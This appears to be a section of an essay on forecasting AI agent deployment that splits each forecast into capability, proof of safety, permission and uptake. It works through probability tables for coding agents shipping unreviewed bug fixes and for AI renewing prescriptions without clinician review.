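Many forecasts of the 2010s failed because one date had to cover several events. A forecaster can avoid this by giving separate probabilities for *capability* (an agent can do the task), *proof of safety* (its maker has evidence that satisfies whoever must decide), *permission* (regulators, insurers and employers allow it) and *uptake* (people use it on the stated scale). If each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, the chance of deployment is their product:

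$$P(\text{deployment}) = P(C)\,P(S\mid C)\,P(R\mid C,S)\,P(U\mid C,S,R)$$

Here $C$ is capability, $S$ is proof of safety, $R$ is permission and $U$ is uptake. The stages can happen in a different order, and the forecaster can rearrange the terms to match. Utah, for example, gave permission before there was proof of safety.

Multiplying the probabilities of four stages, each 70% likely, gives 24%, which is too low if the same advance would help with all of them. A more dependable agent is easier to prove safe, easier to permit and more attractive to buy. Forecasters should therefore estimate each later stage's probability as if the earlier stages had succeeded.

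Before choosing any numbers, it helps to ask how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon anyone could notice it.

| | Driving | Fixing a routine software bug | Renewing a prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely error | A death | Leaked or deleted data | Serious illness or death |
| Can someone reverse it? | No | Usually, by restoring the old version; not after a leak | Sometimes, if a clinician notices in time |
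| When can someone check? | Too late to prevent a crash | Within minutes for most faults; much later for some security holes | Within minutes against a health record; weeks or months for side effects |

Tasks like driving require extremely high reliability before anyone can leave the machine unsupervised. An agent can start with much lower reliability on tasks where errors do little harm, are easy to notice and can be undone, and it can gather evidence while it works.

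#### Two worked examples

The probabilities below are rough judgements about two forecasts for the end of 2028. The first is that a quarter of large American software companies will let agents fix routine bugs and release the fixes without anyone reading the code. The second is that AI will renew 1% of American prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one.

| Stage | Coding agent | Prescribing agent |
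|---|---|---|
| Capability | 95% | 90% |
| Proof of safety | 80% | 50% |
| Permission | 95% | 40% |
| Uptake | 70% | 25% |
| All four | 51% | 4.5% |

The coding agent's capability is hardly in doubt, since agents already fix many bugs. A company can gather proof by releasing fixes to a few users first and withdrawing any that cause trouble, and a large company could run thousands of these trials a month. Permission is mostly the company's own decision, though banks and hospitals must also satisfy regulators. Uptake is the least certain stage because many companies may keep a person reading the code, either because they fear a leak or because reading takes little time. A major leak that investigators traced to an agent would be a reason to lower both the proof and uptake figures.

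For the prescribing agent, capability is again the easy part. Most renewals are routine, and the physicians in Utah rarely disagreed with the AI's approvals. Proof is much harder to get, as the 30,000 renewals show. The agent would also need permission from many states, and probably from insurers.

The figure for uptake is the lowest because IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test, reached few patients in the years after FDA authorization. Prescription renewals need no camera and cost the patient $4, so they could spread faster. But Americans fill billions of prescriptions a year, so 1% would be tens of millions of renewals, and Utah's AI completed fewer than 600 in nine months. If a large pharmacy chain offered AI renewal to every customer, the uptake figure should rise sharply.

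A narrower forecast about the same agent is that, by the end of 2027, an AI in at least one American state will be renewing some prescriptions that no clinician reviews individually. A probability of 70% seems reasonable, because Utah has already given conditional permission and Doctronic needs only to complete its reviews for one group of medicines. The claim that "AI will prescribe drugs by 2028" could mean either this forecast or the broader one, although this one is about 15 times as likely.
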